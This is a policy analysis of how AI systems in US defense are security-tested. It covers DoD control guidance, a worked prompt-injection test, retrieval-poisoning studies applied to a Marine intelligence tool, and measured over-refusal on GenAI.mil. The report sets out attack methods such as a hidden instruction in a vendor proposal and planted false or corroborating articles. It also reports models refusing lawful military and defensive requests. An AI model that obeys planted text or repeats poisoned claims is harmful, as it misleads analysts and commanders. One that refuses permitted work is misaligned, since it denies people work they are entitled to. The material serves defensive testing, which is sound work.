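Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorization, though the authorizing official makes the final decision. DoD wants a new decision if the risk has changed. A scan for known software flaws may not show such a change, because a model's tendency to follow injected instructions usually has no CVE number. A red team could run the same injections against the old and new models and give the official both success rates.

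### Binding rules and advice

DoD calls the guide's content "tailoring guidance and best practices" and lets organizations choose the controls that are appropriate and feasible for their systems. The binding rules come from other policies that the guide cites:

- Every system needs a current authorization before it operates.
- Since October 2023, all defense organizations have had to select controls from CNSSI 1253, even for systems that are not national security systems.
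- Cybersecurity teams must review a deployed system's controls at least once a year.

An organization that departs from the standard set of controls has to document this in its security plan so that the authorizing official can consider it. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but DoD expects organizations to use it in annual reviews and, where feasible, when upgrading a system.

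The guide does not require a prompt injection test, but an authorizing official can still ask for one. DoD acknowledges that no single set of criteria is sufficient for every model and tells teams to agree with the official on what must be shown at each checkpoint. That could include red-team results.

### The four attacks in Appendix B

The table gives the closest wording in Appendix B for each attack.

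| Attack | Closest wording | Phase | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | "Injection Attacks" (3.1.k) | Deployment and use | Possibly the same attack, but DoD does not define the term |
| Jailbreak | None | None | No match |
| Retrieval poisoning | "Model Poisoning" (2.1.a) | Development | Covers changes to training data or to the model, not to documents that a model retrieves |
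| Tool misuse | "Broken Authentication/Access Control" (3.1.l) and "Misconfiguration" (3.1.m) | Deployment and use | Covers mistakes that make misuse easier, but not the misuse of a permitted tool |

The guide uses "injection" in several senses. DoD also lists injection attacks among the threats to the infrastructure used to train models, and uses "Data Injection" for adding records to a training set. A security specialist could reasonably read 3.1.k as SQL injection and never test the system with a planted instruction.

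DoD does not assign controls to individual threats. The 23 threats for deployment and use share one general mitigation and one list of about 120 controls and control enhancements, so "Injection Attacks" has the same controls as intellectual property theft and physical access. Several of these controls could help against the four attacks, such as input validation (SI-10), output filtering (SI-15), information flow enforcement (AC-4) and least privilege (AC-6). Others, such as the rules for passwords and storage media, would not help against a malicious instruction in a document.

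Penetration testing (CA-8) and the controls on audit logs are on the list for development but not on the one for deployment and use. An organization's standard set of controls may still require them, since Appendix B lists only priorities. But a penetration test during development could easily miss an attack that depends on the documents and tools the system has once it is in use. DoD mentions red teams only once, when it explains where ATLAS gets its evidence.

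### How the guide's dates compare with ATLAS

| Date | Publication |
|---|---|
| October 25, 2023 | ATLAS entries on prompt injection, jailbreaks and plugin compromise |
| July 2, 2024 | Version 1 of the guide |
| March 12, 2025 | ATLAS entry on RAG Poisoning |
| April 2025 | MITRE's SAFE-AI report |
| July 14, 2025 | Version 2 of the guide |
| September 2025 | ATLAS entries on agents |

The guide leaves out jailbreaks and never clearly names prompt injection. Timing does not explain this, because both had been in ATLAS for eight months when version 1 appeared and for more than 20 months by version 2. RAG Poisoning had been in ATLAS for four months by version 2. Many of the threats DoD lists, such as "Discover Model Ontology" and "Train Proxy Model," belong to the part of ATLAS about attacks on classifiers. The revision history for version 2 lists administrative edits and new controls for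 models but no new threats, so DoD probably carried over an older list.

DoD could not have included the newer agent entries in the guide, which MITRE began releasing in September 2025 with AML.T0080 through AML.T0086 and a "triggered" form of prompt injection. A team that plans an agent test from the guide alone would have no reminder to check whether an attacker can alter the agent's memory or turn off its safety settings.

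DoD calls its tables a reasonable starting point and sends readers to the ATLAS website for more detail. The tables identify entries only by name, and MITRE has since changed some of the names, so the entries are harder to look up than they would be by ATLAS number. Cunningham and Dotter describe a knowledge graph that lets people query the ATLAS data. If the guide also recorded the numbers, software could compare it with each monthly release and flag new or renamed entries.

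### The more specific mapping in SAFE-AI

Three months before version 2, MITRE published its own mapping from ATLAS threats to SP 800-53 controls. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) gives each threat its own row and divides the controls among four parts of a system: the environment, the AI platform, the model and the data. Each row also lists a related ATLAS number and the risk that remains once the controls are in place. The report covers 100 controls and does not represent an official government position.

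| Attack | Row in SAFE-AI | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, indirect | Indirect Prompt Injection | Least privilege (AC-6), log review (AU-6), restrictions on changes (CM-5), malicious code protection (SI-3), monitoring (SI-4), input validation (SI-10) |
| Prompt injection, direct | Direct Prompt Injection | Access enforcement (AC-3), SI-3, SI-4, SI-10 |
| Jailbreak | No separate row; described under Direct Prompt Injection | The same four |
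| Retrieval poisoning | No exact match; closest are Data Poisoning and Content Manipulation | Among others, boundary protection (SC-7), SI-4, SI-10 |
| Tool misuse | Excessive Agency | Separation of duties (AC-5), AC-6, least functionality (CM-7) |

A second row on tools, Insecure Plugin Design, covers plugins with weak access controls or poor checks on their input.

DoD's list for deployment and use includes all the SAFE-AI controls for direct injection and excessive agency, and all six for indirect injection except log review. The guide's main gap is that it doesn't link attacks to the controls that apply to them, so a defense team could use SAFE-AI to choose from DoD's much longer list.

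SAFE-AI has gaps too. Its copy of the ATLAS matrix omits RAG Poisoning, which MITRE had added the month before. The Content Manipulation row covers changing numbers in a document to deceive an AI system, which is close to planting a false fact. Kressel and colleagues link it to prompt injection (AML.T0051), but a changed number contains no instruction. They also mention the tax agency's forms and Google's DocumentAI, which suggests that some of the material came from civilian work on documents. A defense team would have to adapt those rows.

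The guide's most practical part is a set of interview questions for assessors. Under AC-6, for example, an assessor asks what permissions each plugin has and what keeps a language model from having too much autonomy. However, the expected answers are templates with blanks. When an assessor asks which input validation prevents indirect injection, the system's owner only has to fill in the name of the check, so an owner whose filter misses half of all attacks could still give a complete answer.

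### Following one row to a test

Suppose a contracting office has an assistant that summarizes vendors' proposals. The team starts with "Injection Attacks" (3.1.k) in the guide and turns it into a specific case in which a vendor hides an instruction in its proposal for the assistant to include a competitor's price in the summary. The matching ATLAS entry is AML.T0051.001. The team then chooses three controls to test from those that appear in both DoD's list and SAFE-AI's row on indirect injection.

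| Control | What the control should do here | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation (SI-10) | Catch the instruction before the model receives it | Submit 100 proposals with different hidden instructions, and 100 ordinary ones | An instruction gets through, or the filter blocks an ordinary proposal |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Keep the assistant from opening other vendors' proposals during the task | Use the assistant's own account to request a competitor's file directly, through search and from any stored copy | Any request succeeds |
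| Monitoring (SI-4) | Alert the operators to forbidden requests | Make the same requests without warning the operators | Nobody notices within the agreed time |

The competitor's file contains a made-up price, so the testers can recognize it in a summary. Suppose the filter stops 90 of the 100 hidden instructions and the model tries to follow 4 of the other 10. If the assistant's account cannot open the competitor's file, the price leaks in none of the 100 trials.

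A team that tested only the complete system would report no successful attacks and might credit the filter. If an administrator later let the assistant open every proposal to compare bids, the same 100 attacks would leak the price 4 times. Testing each control separately shows the official which one the result depends on and which future change would require a new test.

The second test also has to use the account the assistant runs under. An organization could apply least privilege carefully to its employees but run the assistant under a service account that can read everything. DoD advises organizations to limit the access of service accounts, among other accounts, in development infrastructure. Limiting that access is just as important once a model is in use.

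### Can network controls contain a model that obeys text?

Critics can object that most of these controls were designed for a different problem. Encryption protects poisoned and genuine documents equally in transit. Multifactor authentication verifies who logged in, but an authorized employee can unknowingly upload a malicious file. Input validation works well for fields such as dates and part numbers, but less well for a proposal, which can contain almost any sentence. Malicious code scanners look for code, so they may miss an injection written in plain English.

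Kressel and colleagues concede much of this in their notes on remaining risk. They write that "there is a limit to how effective the controls can be" because an injection can come from any uncontrolled source. They add that seemingly harmless prompts may exploit unknown flaws in how a model responds. The NCSC similarly argues that developers may never eliminate prompt injection.

Defenders of the approach can reply that a control can prevent harm without changing the model's behavior. Several of the earlier attacks needed access that ordinary controls could have denied. A rule that blocks unknown destinations by default (SC-7(5)) could have stopped the ChatGPT plugin leak. MathGPT's key would have been safer if the program that ran the model's code could not read it. Restrictions on who can change settings (CM-5) might have kept user confirmation on during the one-click attack on OpenClaw.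 DoD lists both SC-7(5) and CM-5 for deployed systems.

The reply is convincing when the attacker needs the system to act outside the model, such as by opening a file, sending data or running a program. It is much weaker when the harm comes from the answer itself, as in the Copilot attack. In the contracting example, a vendor could tell the assistant to describe its bid as the cheapest. The assistant can do this without opening another file, so AC-6 would not prevent it.

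The useful protections against false answers are steps taken outside the model. Ordinary software could extract the prices and rank the bids, or an employee could check the summary against the proposals. Kressel and colleagues suggest human spot checks to guard against manipulated documents. Defense organizations use language models largely for summaries and advice, so access controls leave a substantial part of the risk unaddressed. An authorizing official should therefore ask for results showing both which actions the controls blocked and how often an attacker changed an answer.

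### Changes since version 2

#### The new risk construct

On September 24, 2025, ten weeks after version 2 of the guide, the department announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and relies more on automation and continuous monitoring than the older process the guide is based on. Red-teaming fits naturally in the test phase, but the guide's four sets of tables do not correspond to the five phases. Continuous monitoring would help with language models, which change often, only if it included repeated attacks as well as software scans. In the guide, DoD had said that its chief information officer and CDAO were still defining what an AI system needs for continuous authorization.

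Before using the tables, a team should check the chief information officer's online library for a later version of the guide.

#### The 2026 defense authorization act

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, required the department to develop a cybersecurity policy for AI and machine learning within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). It also required a report on threats and security measures by August 31. It is unclear whether the department met either deadline.

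GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* describes the policy as department-wide and covering industry standards, staff training, AI-specific threats and security throughout a system's life. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists jailbreaks and data poisoning among the risks the policy must address. The required policy would therefore cover jailbreaks, although the guide's tables omit them.

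Section 1513 calls for a security framework for the AI that the department buys, and the framework must weigh the costs of requirements against their benefits (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that the department must then write the framework into its acquisition rules and its cybersecurity certification program for contractors. These requirements would bind companies that develop or host AI for the department, while the guide's advice on choosing controls does not bind them by itself. Contractors would then strongly prefer precise wording, because they could not tell what to test from a requirement to protect against "injection attacks."

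In its text for the 2027 act, a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department. Such reports could show which attacks succeed against defense systems and so which controls deserve priority.

#### NIST's control overlays

NIST is working to link AI systems more closely to SP 800-53. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines a control overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance that adapts a standard baseline. NIST reasons that organizations can manage AI risks much as they manage risks in other software, by selecting existing controls and modifying or supplementing them.

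The August 2025 concept paper proposed five overlays, for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers. NIST aimed to publish the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it released an annotated outline for predictive AI.

NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the agent overlays only as proposed use cases when it was last updated on October 20, 2026. The project's new name follows a September 29 executive order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence." NIST plans to draw on its AI 100-2 taxonomy, which includes indirect prompt injection, so the later overlays should at least start from a more current list of attacks than the guide's.

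The outline from NIST (2026) assumes that a system has a moderate security impact and already uses the matching baseline of controls. SAFE-AI lists penetration testing only in the high-impact baseline. If NIST makes the same assumption for agents, it will have to add penetration testing explicitly, or an organization could apply the whole overlay without anyone testing the agent by attacking it.

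## The Marines' open-source intelligence pilot: when an adversary can write the sources

In 2024 a Marine unit in the Pacific used generative AI to follow what foreign media wrote about the unit. This is open-source intelligence, which draws on public material such as news and social media. In most of the earlier cases, an attacker had to get hostile text into an inbox, a shared folder or an agent's tools. With a tool like the Marines', the attacker only has to publish an article, because the tool is meant to read what foreigners publish.

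### The trial in the Pacific

The 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit is one of the Marine Corps' crisis response units. Its officers described the trial in a call with reporters after the deployment. DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific* covered the call, and MIT Technology Review reported on the trial in April 2025. Captain Kristin Enzenauer, a space operations officer, said that an AI tool from the company Vannevar Labs found and summarized all mentions of the unit in foreign media. Officers presented the results to commanders about every two weeks. The unit also used a generative model to summarize situation reports and similar information. Those summaries are harder for an adversary to poison than the media summaries, because the Marines' own side normally writes the reports.

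DefenseScoop does not describe how the Vannevar tool ranks articles or whether anyone compared its summaries with the original articles. No adversarial test of the tool appears to be public. In December 2024, Lieutenant General Melvin Carter, the Marines' deputy commandant for information, issued guidance under which commands are expected to form groups of specialists to assess generative AI products and list the ones they prefer. Such a group would be well placed to run an adversarial test.

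### Two conditions for a successful attack

A planted text has to pass the same two steps here as in the Copilot tests. The system must select the text, and the model must then give the attacker's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

The first condition is unusually easy to meet here. If the tool collects every mention of the unit, an article only has to name the unit and appear on a site the tool covers. Whether the article then changes the summary depends on the attacker's goal. The attacker might want the summary to present an invented incident as fact, leave out a genuine report, or make foreign opinion look more hostile than it is. One author could achieve the last of these by posting the same complaint on 50 websites. This needs no false statement or hidden instruction, so a filter that looks for either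 would miss it.

### The PoisonedRAG experiments

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three public sets of questions, with databases of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each set and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. For every question, they added five texts to the database that supported the wrong answer. The system retrieved the five texts most similar to the question and gave them to the model. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97, 99 and 91 percent of the questions in the three sets, although the simulated attacker could neither see the database nor query the retriever or the model.

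The size of the database gave almost no protection. A search ranks texts by how closely they match the question, so five close matches rank above millions of texts on other subjects. The attack worked about as well on a database of 21 million passages from Wikipedia.

Each planted text had two parts, a copy of the question and a short passage supporting the wrong answer. Results for each part alone on Natural Questions, one of the datasets, show why an attacker has to meet both conditions.

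| Planted text | Share of the retrieved texts that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| Both together | 96% | 97% |

The experiment's main weakness, as the last row also shows, is that almost everything the model read was planted, so it had very little genuine evidence against the false answer. On another dataset, HotpotQA, the attack's success rate fell from 99 to 41 percent when the system retrieved 50 texts, but 41 percent is still high given that only about a tenth of those texts were planted.

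The planted texts turned up in the search results for 0.3 percent of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers. An operator who regularly checks the tool's general accuracy would therefore probably not notice the attack.

### Competition from genuine sources

Later work shows that the success rate depends heavily on how much genuine material covers the question. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks under the same conditions. With GPT-4o-mini, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62 percent of questions from the Natural Questions dataset. For most of these questions, the search normally found only one text with the correct answer. The success rate fell to 11 percent when the researchers added more correct texts to the database, and to 3 percent when they added even more.

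Other attacks need fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question, presenting the correct answer as out of date. CorruptRAG succeeded 84 to 98 percent of the time across three datasets and four OpenAI models, while PoisonedRAG, with a single text and no access to the retriever, succeeded 52 to 83 percent of the time. In the benchmark, one version of CorruptRAG still succeeded 50 percent of the time after the first addition of correct texts and 20 percent after the second. An intelligence tool may be particularly exposed to this attack because new reports often do correct old ones, and a model that ignored every claimed update would be useless for following the news.

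An attacker can also gain from repetition. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested 432 configurations of a retrieval system. Planting the same content in a second database increased the attacker's influence, while adding a clean source reduced it. Keyword search was generally more exposed than search by meaning or by links between documents. Retrieving more texts raised the chance that a planted one would be among them. This is consistent with the lower success rate with 50 texts, because a longer list can also bring in more genuine reports. It helps the defender only if there are genuine reports left to find.

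The percentages will not carry over to a current intelligence tool. The models in these experiments are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and they were tested on questions with short factual answers rather than on summarizing press coverage. Zhang and colleagues found large differences among the ten models in their benchmark, with Claude the most resistant. However, a model can sometimes reject a false claim about a well-known fact because it learned the fact in training, and it has no such knowledge of what happened in a foreign port last week.

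### Defenses and their costs

Zhang and colleagues tested a language model as a detector for planted instructions. It caught 95 percent of prompt injections but only 10 percent of the CorruptRAG texts, which contain false facts rather than instructions.

A reranker is a more promising defense that also takes fewer resources. It is a second model that compares each search result with the question more carefully and reorders the list. Many commercial systems already use one to improve their answers. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested two rerankers trained only on ordinary documents, in a system built on a small Llama 3 model. The rerankers cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 73 percent to between 32 and 35 percent, and the rate for one version of CorruptRAG from 86 percent to between 3 and 7 percent. Accuracy on questions without an attack rose slightly.

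The researchers then wrote an attack for systems with rerankers. The attack document has a direct, authoritative style and keeps strictly to the question. A stronger version also changes about 1 percent of the text to raise the document's rank. They report that a single such document is still effective. A fair test of a reranker, like that of other defenses, therefore needs attacks written for it.

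Stricter filters remove more planted text but also more genuine text. TrustRAG, which groups the retrieved texts and discards suspicious groups, cut PoisonedRAG's success rate in the benchmark from 62 to 5 percent. But during another attack, which had failed even without a defense, the system's accuracy fell from 99 to 82 percent with TrustRAG in place. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial losses on questions that a model can answer only from retrieved documents. Questions about recent foreign news are of this kind. Many outlets also reprint the same agency report, so a filter that treats similar texts as suspicious could discard genuine news.

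Some newer designs check a text's claims instead of its form. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) add an agent that rates the retrieved texts before the model answers, because a relevant text may be false. They measured whether the agent detected poisoned texts, but not whether the model would have believed them. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) assumes that planted texts will be retrieved and tries to neutralize them afterward. Its tests included planted documents that corroborate one another. An intelligence tool especially needs to be tested against that attack, because agreement between sources is one of the main reasons to believe a report.

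### Propaganda that AI systems read

All of these attackers were researchers. The best-known candidate for a real attack is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming." The articles could reach a model through its training data or through web search, but only the second route is retrieval poisoning.

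Studies disagree about how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55 percent of their answers, debunked them in 48.22 percent and gave no answer in 18.22 percent, according to infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

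A peer-reviewed audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less. On April 22, 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots from two countries, repeating each several times and collecting 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. The researchers criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. Six months later, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that 18 percent of 300 chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources tied to the Russian state. Only two links in the study came from the Pravda network.

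The audit attributes the citations it found to data voids, subjects on which few reliable sources have published anything. Nearly all 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from very specific questions that closely matched the network's own stories. The researchers are probably right to conclude that ordinary users will seldom see such material, but intelligence analysts often ask this kind of question. A Marine unit's visit to a small port may get only a few lines in the local press, and an adversary could easily outnumber those sources. The 5 percent average, which includes questions about widely debunked claims, is therefore a poor guide to what an intelligence tool would do. The experiments with added correct texts support this, because the attacks worked best where genuine material was scarce.

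The wording of a question also affects which sources appear in the answer. Maristany de las Casas found Russian state-linked sources in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions, 18 percent of answers to slanted ones, and 24 percent of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. An analyst who asks for signs of hostility toward a deployment may therefore get more propaganda than one who asks how people have reacted to it.

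Maristany de las Casas recommends that public chatbots block state-linked sources or label them clearly. An intelligence tool cannot simply block them, because analysts need to know what an adversary's media are publishing. If a Russian outlet falsely reports that Marines damaged a fishing boat, a good summary would mention the report and name the outlet. The attack succeeds if the summary presents the damage as fact.

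### Whether analysts would notice

Defenders of such tools can argue that intelligence analysts have always worked with deceptive sources, such as foreign newspapers that carried propaganda. Analysts learn to ask who published a report, what that person could have known and whether anyone independent confirms it. A summary is only a starting point for their own judgment. A tool that covers more outlets than a small staff could read might also expose a propaganda campaign by showing the same story on dozens of sites in one morning.

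This argument is sound as long as the analyst can see the sources. A summary may merge ten articles into one sentence and drop the details that would have raised suspicion, such as an unknown outlet, an odd translation or identical wording. The ten articles may also have one author, and an analyst who reads only "several outlets report" cannot tell whether the reports came from several witnesses or one press release.

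Links to the sources help, but less than they seem to. In one case in *Talking points*, ChatGPT cited an article by the Russian state outlet RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted, and listed it beside verified sources. An analyst who checked only the name of the site would not have known the article came from RT. Lawfare describes how other false stories reach AI systems in a similar way, after passing through enough fringe outlets to fill the search results. Chatbots also rarely warn about the source. In the audit, 30 answers cited a Pravda site without using it to support the false claim, and only one identified the site as a source of disinformation.

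A practical rule is for analysts to check the original articles whenever a claim would change a decision, since the tool would save them little time if they opened every article. The tool can make this easier by attaching a source to each claim, tracing reposted articles to their first publisher and counting independent origins instead of articles. The Marines' summaries went on to commanders, who are further from the originals than the analysts, so officers need to include these details when they brief the claims.

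### A test for an intelligence tool

A fairly small experiment could show whether the tool makes analysts easier to deceive. The testers would copy a few thousand real foreign articles into a closed system and plant false stories among them, because publishing those stories on the open web would contaminate other people's tools.

They would write the questions before the planted documents and before seeing any of the tool's answers, so that they could not pick questions on which the attack happens to work. Some questions should concern events that many outlets covered and others events that hardly anyone did. The planted material should vary as well:

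- one false report from an unknown site
- the same report copied to many sites
- several differently worded reports that support one another
- a report that claims to correct earlier coverage
- an article with a hidden instruction to the model (AML.T0051.001).

For each question, the testers can use the measures from Pereira and colleagues: whether the system retrieved a planted text, how high that text ranked, and whether the system answered correctly, gave the attacker's answer, or refused. Tests of an intelligence tool need one more category, for answers that repeat the false claim but correctly attribute it to its source. Without it, the testers would repeat the mistake that the audit's researchers found in NewsGuard's report and fail a tool for accurately describing propaganda.

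The last part compares analysts who have the tool with analysts who have only the articles and an ordinary search engine. Both groups get the same amount of time. Each analyst answers a question only once, and the testers rotate the questions so that each one appears with and without the tool, and with and without planted documents. Suppose the analysts accept false claims at these rates:

| | No planted documents | Planted documents | Increase |
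|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 2 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 4 |
| With the tool | 2 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 12 |

The planted documents deceive some analysts in both groups, so 14 out of 40 alone would exaggerate the tool's part in the failure. The tool accounts for the difference between the two increases, which is 8 answers in 40, or 20 percentage points. This estimate would be rough with samples this small, and the team would need more questions and analysts before relying on it.

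The same experiment should record how many genuine events each group found. If analysts with the tool find twice as many but are also deceived more often, a commander may still want it for routine monitoring but require someone to read the original articles before anyone acts on its output.

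## GenAI.mil: whether jailbreaks matter when every user is authorized

GenAI.mil is the Defense Department's generative AI service for its whole workforce. In the Marines' trial, any foreign publisher could write what the tool read, but only people the department has authorized can log in to GenAI.mil. Jailbreaks (AML.T0054), in which someone makes a model produce what it is meant to withhold, therefore look less important there, and a test team with limited time might reasonably skip them. Whether the team should skip them depends on what the model's refusals protect.

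### The platform and its users

The War Department launched GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government, and opened it to military personnel, civilian employees and contractors (War Department, 2025). The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which had taken over Task Force Lima's pilots, built the platform. On August 31, 2026, the department added versions of Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are approved at impact level 5 for controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive government information that is not classified but needs specific safeguards.

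Officials encourage everyone to use GenAI.mil. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that Secretary Pete Hegseth told the workforce AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day." Navy and Marine Corps commands had until April 30, 2026, to move to the platform, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to write a complete operations order for an exercise. Nine writers finished the order in six weeks, and the department said such work normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

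The published user counts for GenAI.mil are slightly inconsistent. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said that 1.5 million people were using the platform, compared with 80,000 AI users in the department in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that on September 22 Michael's deputy, James Mazol, put the total at 1.7 million, about half a million of whom used generative AI almost every day. That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the figure in its title to the department's top AI officer. A service cannot have more users in one week than in total, so one of the figures was probably out of date, more likely Mazol's, because the department had already given 1.7 million on August 31.

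Most of the work is routine. The department's release on ChatGPT Mil mentions planning, policy, logistics and administration. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Pentagon officials want to use the platform's models for combat.

### Authorized users and cleared users

An authorized user is someone the department allows to use a particular system. A cleared user has passed a government investigation and is eligible to see classified information up to a certain level. GenAI.mil holds no classified information, so its users do not need a clearance. Even cleared people may see a classified file only if their work requires it, a rule known as need-to-know. A similar rule applies to much unclassified material, so a contracting officer can be authorized to use GenAI.mil without being entitled to read another office's medical records or a competitor's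 bid.

Authorization to use GenAI.mil therefore determines who can log in, but not which files each person may read. File permissions will become harder to determine when the department extends leading commercial models to its secret and top secret networks and to special access programs, which restrict information to a short list of people, as Mazol said it would. Every user there will have a clearance, but most will lack need-to-know for most of the information.

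### What is public about the security testing

Work on a version of ChatGPT for CUI began in February 2026. In June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but it appeared at the end of August. A former defense official who took part in such tests called the process "arduous," according to Nextgov. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) builds the separate environment where the model runs. The National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways attackers could get into that environment or the model could get out of it.

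Neither question is about what an authorized user could get the model to reveal, or what a hostile document could make it do. The testers may have covered both, but the department has not published the attacks they tried, the number of attempts or any attack success rate. The former official described the process in general rather than the results for ChatGPT Mil.

The same official said that preparing a model involves tracking users and "their unique security conditions." This suggests that the platform has some of the information needed to limit what each user can retrieve. Nothing public shows whether it applies such limits before documents reach the model or relies on the model to enforce them.

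### The case for ignoring jailbreaks

One reason to worry less about jailbreaks is that the department knows who its users are. A defense employee who misuses a government system that records logins risks losing their career and possibly being prosecuted, whereas a member of the public can open a commercial chatbot account under a false name.

Logging deters people who expect someone to read the logs. According to a Department of War notice, GenAI.mil had received tens of millions of prompts by late June 2026. If the total was 30 million over six months and a monitor flagged one prompt in a thousand, reviewers would have had about 165 alerts a day. Monitoring can also record misuse without stopping it. Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on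 Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains.

Another argument is that most of what commercial models refuse to discuss is not a defense secret. Commercial models are trained not to explain how terrorists build bombs in order to protect the public from their users, but a soldier who has to find such bombs needs that information and can get much of it from a field manual. Someone with bad intentions could avoid leaving a record on a government system by downloading an open model and removing its refusals, which the published adapters for Llama 2 showed is possible.

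This argument weakens if the department's models can do things that public ones cannot. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Michael has said AI companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons, and that he named Anthropic's Mythos as an example of the concern. If a defense network had a model that was unusually skilled at hacking and rarely refused requests, the model's help would itself be worth guarding.

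### Measured refusals of military requests

The remaining argument is that refusals obstruct lawful work, and researchers have tried to measure how often this happens. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues had US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask, then put them to 31 public models and three military ones. All the researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if commercial ones look unsuitable.

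| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected, blank or lacking information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7% | 33.8% | 2.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 15.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |

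DeepSeek R1, the model that answered most often, is an open Chinese model that any adversary can download. This supports the view that refusals on GenAI.mil would keep little general knowledge from an enemy.

The percentages are much weaker evidence about ordinary work on GenAI.mil, because the veterans chose questions that a model was likely to refuse. If one prompt in 50 on the platform resembled them and a model refused 60 percent of those, these refusals would affect only 1.2 percent of all prompts. FitzGerald and colleagues also used commercial interfaces instead of the department's versions, and newer models have since replaced most of those they tested.

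On the other hand, the share of useful answers may be lower than the table shows. Software searched each response for phrases such as "I can't," and a second model judged only the responses that contained one, so a vague response without such a phrase would count as an answer. Three judge models agreed with one another at least 98.6 percent of the time, but the researchers had not yet checked them against responses labeled by people.

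Refusals also affect people who defend networks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* examined 2,390 prompts from a student competition in which teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Models refused requests containing words associated with attacks 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8 percent of requests about hardening a system, one of the most basic defensive tasks. Models were more likely to refuse when users said they had permission. According to Scale Labs, removing such statements lowered the refusal rate from 21.8 to 13.7 percent.

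A user's claim of permission is not fully reliable, since attackers make the same claim. But GenAI.mil identifies users when they log in. The application could put the user's verified role in the system prompt, where the user cannot edit it, or route cyber defense teams to a model that refuses fewer requests.

Frequent refusals may also make real attacks harder to detect. An employee who gets a refusal on a lawful task will probably reword the request, perhaps as a story or a training exercise, both standard jailbreak methods. A monitor that looks for these methods would then flag many honest employees, making a hostile insider easier to miss.

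#### Removing the refusals

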